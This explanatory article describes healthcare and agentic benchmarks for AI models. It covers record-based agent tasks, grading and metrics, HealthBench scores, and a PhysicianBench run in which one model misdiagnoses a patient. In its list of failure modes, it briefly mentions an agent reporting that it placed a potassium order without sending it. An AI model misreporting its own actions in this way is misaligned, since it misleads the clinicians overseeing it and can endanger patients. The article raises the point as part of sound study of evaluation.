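# Healthcare and agentic reinforcement-learning benchmarks for frontier AI models, and what they measure

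## What is a clinical or agentic benchmark, and how does one work?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which AI developers and researchers use to compare models. A clinical benchmark uses tasks from medicine, such as answering a patient's question or writing a referral. An agentic benchmark tests whether a model can carry out a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Some benchmarks are both clinical and agentic because they have a model work in a simulated hospital record system. Most of the models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They are built on large language models, which take in text and generate text.

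The first medical tests of language models were exams, usually MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin gave three frontier models 500 of its questions, and the models scored between 90.2% and 97.4%, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. But exams leave out most of a clinician's work, and Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research, cited a review that found only 5% of evaluations used real patient data. Later tests graded conversations, notably OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health dialogues. Since 2025, researchers have also built tests in which an agent reads patient records and places orders. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025),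 Jonathan Chen, a Stanford professor of medicine who works on such tests, says that AI agents, unlike chatbots, can take actions.

### Patient records and the FHIR standard

An agent that works in medicine needs access to an electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores patients' records and that clinicians use to place orders. Hospitals use different EHR products, so other programs read and write records through a standard format and interface called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR divides a record into typed entries: Observation for laboratory results and blood pressure readings, Condition for diagnoses, MedicationRequest for prescriptions, and ServiceRequest for referrals and scan orders. A program uses two basic web commands, GET to fetch entries and POST to create them. Codes from shared lists specify what each entry means. For example, 2823-3 stands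 for serum potassium in LOINC, the list for laboratory tests.

Most commercial EHR vendors support FHIR, so researchers can build a test system by loading de-identified records onto a free FHIR server. An agent operates this system with much the same requests it would send to a hospital's EHR.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a clinician gives an agent this instruction: find the patient's latest potassium result, and order a replacement if it is low. Potassium is a mineral in the blood, and too little or too much can disturb the heartbeat. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) includes a task with nearly the same wording, and this example uses its dosing rule. For every 0.1 millimoles per litre below a threshold of 3.5, the agent should order 10 milliequivalents (mEq) of oral potassium. Our invented patient has two results on file, 3.9 from two days ago and 3.2 from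 this morning. The latest is 0.3 below the threshold, so the right order is 30 mEq.

The *task* consists of the instruction, whatever background the agent needs, and the criteria for success. In MedAgentBench, the background is the current date and time, the codes for the test and the drug, and the dosing rule, which a hospital's record administrators would supply in practice. The *environment* is the simulated system in which the agent acts. In MedAgentBench, it is a FHIR server holding 785,207 entries from the records of 100 de-identified Stanford patients. The *harness* is the software between the model and the environment that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its requests.

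A run begins when the harness sends the model the instruction, the background and a list of available functions. The model replies with a GET request for the patient's Observations under code 2823-3. The harness passes the request to the server and returns the response, which contains both results. If all goes well, the model picks this morning's result of 3.2, calculates the dose, and replies with a POST request for a MedicationRequest of 30 mEq by mouth. The harness reports success, and the model ends the run with a finish command and the value 3.2. The run takes three rounds, and MedAgentBench allows up to eight. The complete log of messages, tool calls and results is called the *trajectory*.

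The model can fail in several ways, only some of which concern medicine. It might use the older result and order nothing. It might get the arithmetic wrong, or say it has ordered potassium without sending the order. It might also format its response incorrectly. Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of early 2025, produced invalid actions in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped a request in code formatting that the instructions prohibited. Other models failed because they gave the right laboratory value in a full sentence when the grader required only a number.

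A score thus measures a model and its harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The harness can have a large effect. Dent (2026) fixed six software faults outside the models in *HealthCraft*, a simulated emergency department. From one version to the next, GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.264 to 0.546, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 0.730 to 0.634.

### From the log to a score

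The *grader* scores a finished run. For the potassium order, a few lines of code can check that the patient and drug are right, the dose is 30 mEq, and the route is by mouth. Designers still have to choose what the code inspects. Jiang and colleagues check the text of the POST request but never execute it. This leaves the record unchanged, so they don't have to restart the server, which takes about 90 seconds, after every task. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) instead starts a fresh server for each task, lets the order go through, and then queries the record. This is slower, but it confirms that the order is in the record, not just that the agent sent a well-formed request.

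Code cannot grade everything. If the agent must also write a note to the ward doctor, for example, the designers would draw up a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often with weights. The criteria might be that the note gives the value 3.2, states the dose, and proposes a repeat test. A physician could check each item, but physicians are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use a *model judge*, an AI model that reads the note or the whole trajectory and decides which criteria it meets. Model judges can handle free text, but their verdicts can vary from one reading to the next, and Anthropic advises checking them against human experts.

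Some rubrics also mark items as safety-critical if failing them could seriously harm a real patient. For this task, one such item might require the agent to check the patient's kidney function before ordering anything, since failing kidneys clear potassium slowly and an ordinary dose can raise the level dangerously high. Without that item, an agent that orders 30 mEq of potassium for a patient with kidney failure gets full marks.

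The last part is the *metric*, which summarizes many runs in one number. The most common is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model fully completes in a single attempt. It gives no partial credit, so an agent that finds the right value but orders the wrong dose fails the task. The best model in the original MedAgentBench results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 209 of 300 tasks, a pass@1 of 69.67%.

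Pass@k and pass^k extend pass@1 to repeated attempts. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt at a task, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.75 and k = 3, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%.

### The same run as reinforcement learning

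Reinforcement learning is a training method in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a score for how well it did, and changes so that high scores become more likely. Its terms apply directly to the potassium task.

| Term | Meaning | In the potassium task |
|---|---|---|
| State | The full condition of the environment at one moment | Everything on the record server, read or unread |
| Action | One move by the agent | A GET request, a POST request or the finish command |
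| Observation | What the agent receives after an action | The two potassium results; the confirmation of the order |
| Trajectory | The full record of one run | Every message, request and response, in order |
| Reward | The number given to a trajectory | 1 if the order and the answer are right, otherwise 0 |

State and observation differ because the agent sees only what it asks for. The kidney results may be on the server, but an agent that never requests them acts as if they did not exist. Liu and colleagues model their clinical tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information. At step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ based on the instruction and the observations so far. The environment then moves from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), where T is a fixed rule under which a GET request leaves the record unchanged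 and a POST request adds an entry.

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions. In the setup described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the language model supplies the policy, so training the agent means adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The aim is to raise the average reward over the trajectories the model produces.

Suppose the model tries the potassium task eight times. Three attempts use this morning's result and score 1, while five use the old one and score 0. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the three successful attempts more probable and those in the other five less so. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, note that GRPO, a widely used algorithm, can improve the model only when scores differ, so it gains nothing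 from a task if all eight attempts score the same. Several of their interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

### One piece of software, two uses

The tasks, environment, harness and grader are the same whether developers use them to test a model or to train it. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub for such software, describes training environments and agent tests as "basically the same thing (dataset + harness + scoring rules)". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats environments as places where developers both train and evaluate agents. In a benchmark, the model's weights stay fixed and the scores are put in a table for people to read, whereas a training algorithm uses the scores to change the weights and then runs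 the tasks again.

Some environments built for evaluation are later used for training, and vice versa. TravelPlanner began as a benchmark for planning trips, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes its use for training, partly because it is free and many copies can run locally at once. HealthCraft was designed to fit into a training loop, but Dent released it only for evaluation and warns that its reward formula is not yet suitable for training. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber those for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Developers can also select successful trajectories and train a model to imitate them, which is supervised fine-tuning and needs no reward during training.

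Benchmarking and training place different demands on the task and the grader. A task that every model fails can still be informative in a benchmark because it shows what models can't yet do, but in training it gives the algorithm no difference between attempts to learn from. Grader errors also affect the two uses differently. Suppose the potassium grader accepted any order containing the word "potassium". An analyst who noticed could discount the results, but a training algorithm would reinforce careless orders along with correct ones.

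### Can do it, does it reliably, is safe to use here

People cite benchmark scores to support three claims, and the evidence for each differs. The weakest claim is capability, meaning that the model can do the task. A good pass@1 score supports this directly, at least for tasks like those in the benchmark.

Reliability means that the model does the task every time, including when small things change. Suppose two models both score 70% at pass@1. One solves the same 70% of tasks on every attempt, while the other has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Their pass^3, the share of tasks solved on all three attempts, would be 70% and 34%. A hospital could restrict the first model to the tasks it does well, but the second has no tasks that it solves reliably. Jiang and colleagues chose pass@1 because medicine tolerates few errors. That choice excludes lucky retries, but one attempt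 per task cannot distinguish these two models. Real models fall in between, such as GPT-5.5, which had a pass@1 of 46.3% on PhysicianBench and a pass^3 of 28%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^3 would have been about 10%, so it must solve some tasks fairly dependably and others seldom.

Reliability involves more than consistency across repeated runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also reworded instructions, injected tool failures, and asked agents how confident they were in their results. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks outside medicine. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Most models coped well with broken tools, yet many still did worse when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. The study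 used only one harness per benchmark, so the exact figures might differ under another set-up, but the finding is enough to show that reliability can't be inferred from an accuracy score.

Whether a model is safe to deploy depends on the setting as well as the model. Its remaining errors must be rare and mild enough to accept, given the patients, staff and checks in that setting. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. In the potassium task, the agent acts as an assistant if its order waits for a physician's signature and as an autonomous system if the order goes straight to the pharmacy, but its benchmark score is the same either way.

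The mix of patients in a benchmark also affects what its average score measures. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identifies 332 mental health conversations among the 5,000 in HealthBench. About 89 of the 332 (26.8%) involve postpartum depression, 15 (4.5%) suicidal crisis and 3 (0.9%) psychosis. A service for people in crisis would learn very little from the overall average about how well a model responds to its callers.

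*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) argues that tests should cover how an agent works as well as what it delivers, because an unsafe process can still produce a correct result. An agent that correctly orders 30 mEq for one patient without checking the kidney results may badly harm the next.

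## What do tests of medical answers measure?

The simplest medical benchmarks give a model a question and mark its answer. MedQA's multiple-choice questions each have one correct option, so a program can mark the test without medical judgement. This made MedQA a convenient way to compare models while they still got many questions wrong. In the study that TechTarget reported, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 differed by only 16 questions out of 500, and OpenEvidence, an AI tool made for clinicians, answered three fewer questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6.

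Ethan Goh, who directs an AI evaluation group at Stanford, was already calling such tests saturated in May 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Newer knowledge tests have become saturated too. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that audits medical benchmarks, re-ran eight of them and counted a test as saturated if its three best models each scored at least 85 out of 100. Three tests of medical knowledge met that definition. A poor MedQA score would still be a warning sign, but good scores hardly distinguish frontier models from one another. They also don't show how a model would handle a patient who mentions only half the symptoms, when there are no answer choices.

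### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to grade free-text replies. It has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages between a chatbot and a member of the public or a health professional. Some are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make models fail. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the model has to write the best possible reply to the user's last message. OpenAI had 262 physicians, who have practised in 60 countries between them, write a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation.

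Each criterion is worth positive points if it describes something a good reply should contain, and negative points if it describes something a good reply should not contain. A model judge (GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's original runs) uses the conversation to grade the reply on each criterion separately. The score is the sum of the positive and negative points the reply receives, divided by the total positive points available.

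In an invented example, a woman writes to a model that her father takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. He started an antibiotic two days ago, and this morning his gums bled. She asks whether the bleeding can wait for his appointment next week. The model's reply is that she should call his clinic today, but also that he should skip his warfarin until the appointment.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
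|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call his doctor or clinic today for a blood test | +8 | Yes |
| Explains that some antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin | +5 | No |
| Asks which antibiotic he is taking | +2 | No |
| Advises changing the warfarin dose without medical advice | −6 | Yes |

The reply earns 8 of 15 possible points and loses 6, so it scores 2/15, or about 0.13. If it had also explained the interaction and asked about the antibiotic, it would have scored 9/15, or 0.60, with the dangerous advice still in it. A harmless reply that covered those two smaller points but omitted "call today" would score 7/15, or 0.47. A single reply can score below zero, but the benchmark average cannot, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of an open-source version of the test.

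The choice of criteria determines which qualities affect the score. Inspect Evals puts 39% of the criteria under completeness, 33% under accuracy, 16% under context awareness (which includes noticing that information is missing), 8% under communication and 4% under following instructions. A thorough reply therefore tends to score higher than a brief one, even when both are correct.

OpenAI also released two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for models. HealthBench Consensus tests only 34 kinds of behaviour on which physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies to emergency care, across 3,671 conversations.

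At launch, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60, xAI's Grok 3 scored 0.54, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.52, and GPT-4o from August 2024 scored 0.32, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Independent re-runs gave somewhat different scores. In February 2026, contributors to Inspect Evals tested three older models on 250 conversations from each version, using the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the judge.

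| Model | HealthBench, published | HealthBench, re-run | Hard, published | Hard, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

In the re-runs, the three models kept the same order on the full benchmark, but the gaps between them shrank. On the Hard version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose tenfold and couldn't be distinguished from o1's, given a standard error of about 0.02 on each. The re-runs show that a HealthBench score means little without its judge and benchmark version. OpenAI's published figures aren't necessarily wrong, because the re-runs used a different sample, a different judge and, for Gemini, a different model version.

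Scores on the full benchmark have barely moved since. In a December 2025 re-run, GPT-5.1 and o3 both scored about 0.50. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 56.9 out of 100 for that much newer model before any correction for length, which is below o3's published 60. The lower score is unlikely to mean that GPT-6 Astra is worse at medicine than o3. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for frontier models, a level beyond which differences in score come mostly from noise in the grading. *InclusionMed* left HealthBench out of its index because models of very different strength scored too close together.

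### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released a replacement, HealthBench Professional. Its 525 cases are conversations between a clinician and a chatbot about care consultation, writing and documentation, or medical research. For example, the clinician might ask about the next step for a particular patient or request a referral letter. As before, the model writes the next reply, and a judge grades it against a rubric that physicians wrote for that case. OpenAI deliberately included many cases that were hard for its own recent models.

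The official score includes a correction for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. If S is the raw score on a 100-point scale and L the average length of a model's replies in characters, the corrected score is

S − 1.47 × (L − 2,000) / 500.

The length correction lowers GPT-6 Astra's score by 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7, for replies averaging 3,185 characters. GPT-5.5 averaged 3,818 characters and loses more than 5 points, falling from 57.2 to 51.8. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. OpenAI applies a steeper rate of 2.99 to the original HealthBench, where the correction changes which model comes first. GPT-5.6 Terra beats GPT-6 Astra on raw score, 58.7 to 56.9, but trails it after correction, 57.0 to 58.3.

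The correction removes an easy way to inflate a score, but it is crude. It deducts as much for a needed warning as for padding of the same length, and the warning can make up for the deduction only if a physician wrote a criterion for it.

The first four and last two model rows below, and the figure for physicians, come from OpenAI's own runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported the launch scores.

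| System | Date of score | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | April 2026 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 43.8 |
| Physicians | April 2026 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 64.7 |

The top two rows use the same underlying model. ChatGPT for Clinicians adds search over peer-reviewed medical sources and other features for clinical work, and scores almost 11 points higher. The Decoder cautions that nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this gain comes from the clinical features and how much from the way OpenAI built the test. By September, GPT-6 Astra had passed the clinical product's launch score.

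In *InclusionMed*, researchers outside OpenAI have since run 22 models on the benchmark, eight times per case. The paper reports detailed results for the ten models that ranked highest in its overall index. All ten scored highest on patient communication, with a median of 69.1. Medical calculation had the lowest median, 47.0, followed by safety and ethics at 48.8. Among the skills, scores varied most on safety and ethics, from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. In psychiatry, scores ranged from 23.0 for Qwen3.8 Max to 70.2 for GPT-6 Astra. All ten models scored lower on planning and carrying out treatment than on assessment and diagnosis.

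At most 34 cases test calculation and at most 32 test communication, so a difference of a few points in either category could be due to chance. The 47-point gap in psychiatry is less likely to be.

### The comparison with physicians

OpenAI has used both benchmarks to claim that its models outperform doctors. On the original HealthBench, physicians working without AI averaged 0.13, according to Inspect Evals. OpenAI also gave physicians replies from its models to improve on. They scored 0.31 when given replies from its September 2024 models, which scored lower alone. When given replies from the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, they scored 0.48, while the models alone scored 0.49.

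A physician can get a low score by writing two sound sentences that meet few of the criteria, so the doctors' 0.13 doesn't mean that they answer 13% of health questions correctly. The invented warfarin reply also scored 0.13, but it contained dangerous advice. OpenAI itself pointed out, as The Decoder noted, that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. They ask questions, examine the patient and arrange to see them again. The test leaves out these steps and grades doctors on a form of writing that chatbots produce routinely.

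The comparison in HealthBench Professional is fairer to the doctors. They answered questions from fellow clinicians, in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. Its reference questions and documentation tasks are also closer to what physicians write at work. The doctors scored 43.7, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8) and well above xAI's Grok 4.20 (36.1). So in April 2026, OpenAI's models and Claude Opus 4.7 clearly outscored the doctors, but not every frontier model did.

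OpenAI built the test, supplied the judge and ran the comparison, which is a reason for doubt, but two facts weigh against dismissing the result. First, the test over-represents cases that OpenAI's own models found hard, which should lower those models' scores relative to the physicians'. Second, in the outside runs for *InclusionMed*, six of the ten leading models, including some from Anthropic, Google and xAI, scored above the physicians' 43.7 in each of five kinds of clinical work. Those runs still used OpenAI's rubrics and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, as judge, so they rule out favouritism in running the test but not in its design.

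OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a further experiment, judged by physicians rather than a model. One group of physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models, 3,500 replies in total. The panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free ChatGPT users had at the time, above the physicians' on accuracy, communication and completeness, among other qualities. It also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context it needed. This is better evidence than a rubric score, although OpenAI published few details and again ran the study itself.

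Together, the results make it likely that the best models now write better replies to written medical questions than most physicians would. This matters because, by OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. But the results cover only written replies, and most of a doctor's work consists of other tasks.

### MedHELM and the range of medical tasks

*MedHELM* (2025) starts from a list of jobs that a health system might give to a language model, whereas HealthBench and its successor start from conversations. Researchers at Stanford worked with 29 clinicians to draw up a taxonomy of 121 tasks in 22 subcategories and five broad categories. They then assembled 35 benchmarks, 17 existing and 18 new, to cover every subcategory. MedHELM is a medical offshoot of HELM, a general framework for testing language models.

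| Category | Range for most models, 2025 (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.61–0.76 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

Models did best on tasks that required readable text and worst on administration. The categories contain different benchmarks and measures, which the researchers converted to a common scale, so the tests themselves may explain some of the differences in scores between categories. Still, all ten models in *InclusionMed* showed a similar pattern a year and a half later, scoring higher on patient communication than on clinical decision-making.

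Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that HealthBench was "highly complementary" to MedHELM because it concentrates on situations outside health systems. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge notes would learn more from MedHELM's note-writing tests than from HealthBench's average. But averaging MedHELM's 35 benchmarks into a single ranking gives more weight to the categories that have more benchmarks.

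Neither suite shows whether an answer suits the country where the patient lives. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria that physicians curated, and contrasts it with HealthBench, which doesn't cover guidelines specific to China. HealthBench gives a reply credit for every criterion it meets, while ClinConsensus gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer criteria than a threshold set with physicians' help, which is 10 of the 30 in its main measure. A model therefore can't earn a respectable average on ClinConsensus from many answers that each meet only a few criteria.

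### General models and specialist clinical tools

Hospitals can choose between general-purpose models and products made for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Their makers say the clinical products perform better on clinical questions, but don't disclose the underlying models or how they trained them. Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, whose study in *Nature Medicine* supplied the MedQA figures above, compared both products with three general models on three tests. The results for the first two tests come from TechTarget, and those for the third come from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

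| System | MedQA, 500 questions (%) | HealthBench, 500 items (0–100) | Real clinical queries, 100 (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models did better than both specialist products on all three. On the real queries, the specialist products did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search, which scored 3.27.

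The first version of the paper used only MedQA and HealthBench, and one reviewer criticized it harshly. OpenAI built HealthBench, an OpenAI model did all the grading, and an OpenAI model was among the winners. MedQA and HealthBench are both public, so any of the general models might have been trained on them. The researchers sent questions to the general models through programming interfaces but typed them into the specialist products by hand in a browser, where hidden instructions and length limits may apply. The specialist products are reference tools that look up sources, whereas HealthBench rewards long, free-standing replies. A second reviewer asked whether it was fair to mark down tools for professionals on communication if the criteria were written with patients in mind.

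In response, the researchers replaced the single judge with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They also added the third test, which matters more. Its 100 queries came from NYU Langone clinicians who had used a secure version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians rated the replies on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them, and each reply got three ratings. All twelve ranked the general models above the specialist products. OpenEvidence lost most on clarity, where it averaged 2.84. The physicians found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or invented facts.

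The first reviewer replied that this physician study should be the main evidence and HealthBench a supplement, since three of the tested models were now grading themselves and the other models. That seems right. GPT-5.2's score of 88 in the HealthBench column is also far above anything OpenAI has reported for its own models on the full benchmark, so it is comparable only with the other scores in that column.

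There are doubts about the physician study too. Its queries were ones that clinicians had typed into GPT, so they are the kind people take to a chatbot. Queries from UpToDate's own users might have favoured UpToDate. The researchers did not match the replies' length or format, or compare cost, speed or citation quality. A physician who needs to check a dose against a source may care more about the citation than the prose. The second reviewer also pointed to another benchmark, NOHARM, on which a specialist model narrowly beat the best general one.

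The study is therefore good evidence that a clinical label doesn't guarantee better answers, but it doesn't show that adapting a model to medicine is useless. Adaptation may help, since GPT-5.4 scored far higher inside ChatGPT for Clinicians than outside it in OpenAI's own figures.

### Acting on records and following patients

Every test in this section ends when the model has produced its answer. In the warfarin case, a good reply tells the daughter to call the clinic today. The benchmark doesn't measure whether her father gets a blood test, whether anyone acts on the result, or whether someone checks again once he finishes the antibiotic. The rubric gives 2 points for asking which antibiotic he takes, but nobody answers the question, so the score doesn't measure what the model would do with the reply. Asking is also a weak point for models. In *InclusionMed*, rubric items on gathering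 and clarifying information had the lowest median pass rate of the eight kinds, 66.1%, and seven of the ten models did worst on them.

Few benchmarks cover care over time. InclusionMed collected 388 medical benchmarks, of which 79 involved several rounds of interaction. Only seven of the 1,034 tasks in the five benchmarks it finally used were about follow-up and monitoring. OpenAI runs simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm in which an artificial user responds to what the model writes, so a poor early reply can affect the rest of the exchange. But OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its safety policies, not whether the simulated person ends up better off.

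The other large omission is whether a model acts correctly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced agents that operate healthcare software themselves. A model that writes an excellent paragraph about potassium replacement may still order potassium for the wrong patient, and no test of answers would catch the mistake.

Models rank differently on the two kinds of work. *InclusionMed* reports a reasoning score, which averages HealthBench Professional and a set of 312 diagnostic cases, and an agency score, which averages three benchmarks where models carry out tasks with tools. Of 22 models, GPT-6 Astra came first in reasoning and eighth in agency. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was eleventh in reasoning and fourth in agency, and GPT-6 Luna was eighth in reasoning and twentieth in agency.

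## What do tests of clinical agents measure?

MedAgentBench, the source of the potassium task, consists of 300 tasks that clinicians wrote from ten templates. Liu and colleagues describe most of the tasks as single steps, such as retrieving one laboratory value or placing one order. The instructions also include much of the medical knowledge needed, such as the dosing rule in the potassium task.

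Models soon became good at this. The first results, in 2025, ranged from 4.0% to 69.67%, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, then reached 91.0% in the paper that introduced a second version of MedAgentBench. Adding a memory component to the agent raised the score to 98.0% without changing the model. The second version also has harder tasks. *GRASP* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists these as multi-step decisions, coordinated changes to the record and clinical safety protocols.

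### One consultation in PhysicianBench

PhysicianBench, released in May 2026, tests longer tasks. Its 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician sends a specialist a question, and the specialist reads the patient's record and replies with advice. Liu and colleagues started from 185 cases and required each to involve at least two steps of reasoning and several kinds of data. The tasks span 21 specialties and take about 27 tool calls each. Of the agent's 14 tools, nine search the record, four create entries in it (prescriptions, referrals and test orders, appointments, and messages), and one writes files.

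In one task, the agent acts as an endocrinologist, a hormone specialist. A 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency has messaged to say she feels worse. Her body makes too little cortisol, so she takes hydrocortisone to replace it. She is tired, has little appetite, and has a fast heartbeat and unstable blood pressure. The agent must find out which form of the disease she has, decide whether her dose is high enough, and save a management plan that covers the dose, tests, referrals and what to do if she doesn't improve.

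Treatment depends on the form of the disease. In primary adrenal insufficiency (Addison's disease), the adrenal glands themselves fail, so patients lack cortisol and usually also aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt and blood pressure. In secondary adrenal insufficiency, the glands lack the signal to make cortisol but still produce aldosterone.

Liu and colleagues published a run of this task by Claude Opus 4.6. The agent began with broad searches. The problem list contained only "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified". The medication list showed 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day and steroid eye drops. After several narrower searches, many of which returned nothing, the agent opened the clinical notes. A telephone note from earlier that month recorded secondary adrenal insufficiency, diagnosed in 2019 and attributed to long-term steroid eye drops and opioid use.

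The agent called this note very informative, then concluded that the patient had primary disease. It cited her high renin, an enzyme that rises when the body lacks aldosterone, as well as sodium at the low end of normal and potassium at the high end. But her aldosterone was 37 ng/dL, which counts against that diagnosis because failing adrenal glands make little aldosterone. The agent's plan added fludrocortisone, a drug that replaces aldosterone. She didn't need it, and it can raise blood pressure, lower potassium and overload the body with fluid.

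The plan also raised her hydrocortisone to 20 mg a day and mentioned a cardiology referral. Placing the referral required a POST request to create a ServiceRequest, but the agent never sent one. It saved the plan as a text file and stopped after 44 tool calls.

Liu and colleagues grade this task at six checkpoints, and the run passed two. They describe the four failures, so the two passes listed below are inferred by elimination.

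| Checkpoint | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves the cause, current doses, hormone results, blood pressure and heart rate | Code and model | Fail |
| Judges whether the dose is adequate and identifies the form of the disease | Model judge | Fail |
| Proposes a specific new dose, with reasons | Model judge | Pass |
| Places a cardiology referral | Code | Fail |
| Explains what to do if she doesn't improve | Model judge | Pass |
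| Saves a complete plan without unsafe advice, such as fludrocortisone | Model judge | Fail |

To check the referral, code searches the server for a matching entry dated after the task began, so an older referral doesn't count. When a grader combines code and a model, the code calculates the correct value from the record, the model finds the corresponding value in the agent's text, and the code compares the two values.

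It's debatable whether the failed referral was an order that the agent described but never placed, as Liu and colleagues class it. The published lines of the plan recommend a referral only if her blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. Waiting may have been a poor decision, but that's a different error from failing to place a planned order.

### Scores on PhysicianBench

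The full benchmark has 670 checkpoints, and a task counts as completed only if all of its checkpoints pass. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks, at 46.3%. Skill at answering medical questions didn't carry over to this work. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores on MedQA and on the real clinical queries from NYU Langone, but it completed only 6.0% of the tasks.

In November, *InclusionMed* re-ran the benchmark on newer models, using the benchmark's own agent software. The table shows one model per developer at each date.

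| Developer | May 2026 (%) | November 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.7 | Claude Fable 5.1: 62 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 6.0 | Gemini 4 Argon: 59 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro: 18.7 | V4.1 Flash: 55 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Plus: 13.7 | Qwen3.8 Max: 53 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20: 5.3 | Grok 4.7: 47 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 46.3 | GPT-6 Astra: 46 |

The May scores are averages of three runs. The November scores come from a single run of 100 tasks, so chance could easily shift them by several points. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 (61%) and Gemini 4 Argon are effectively tied.

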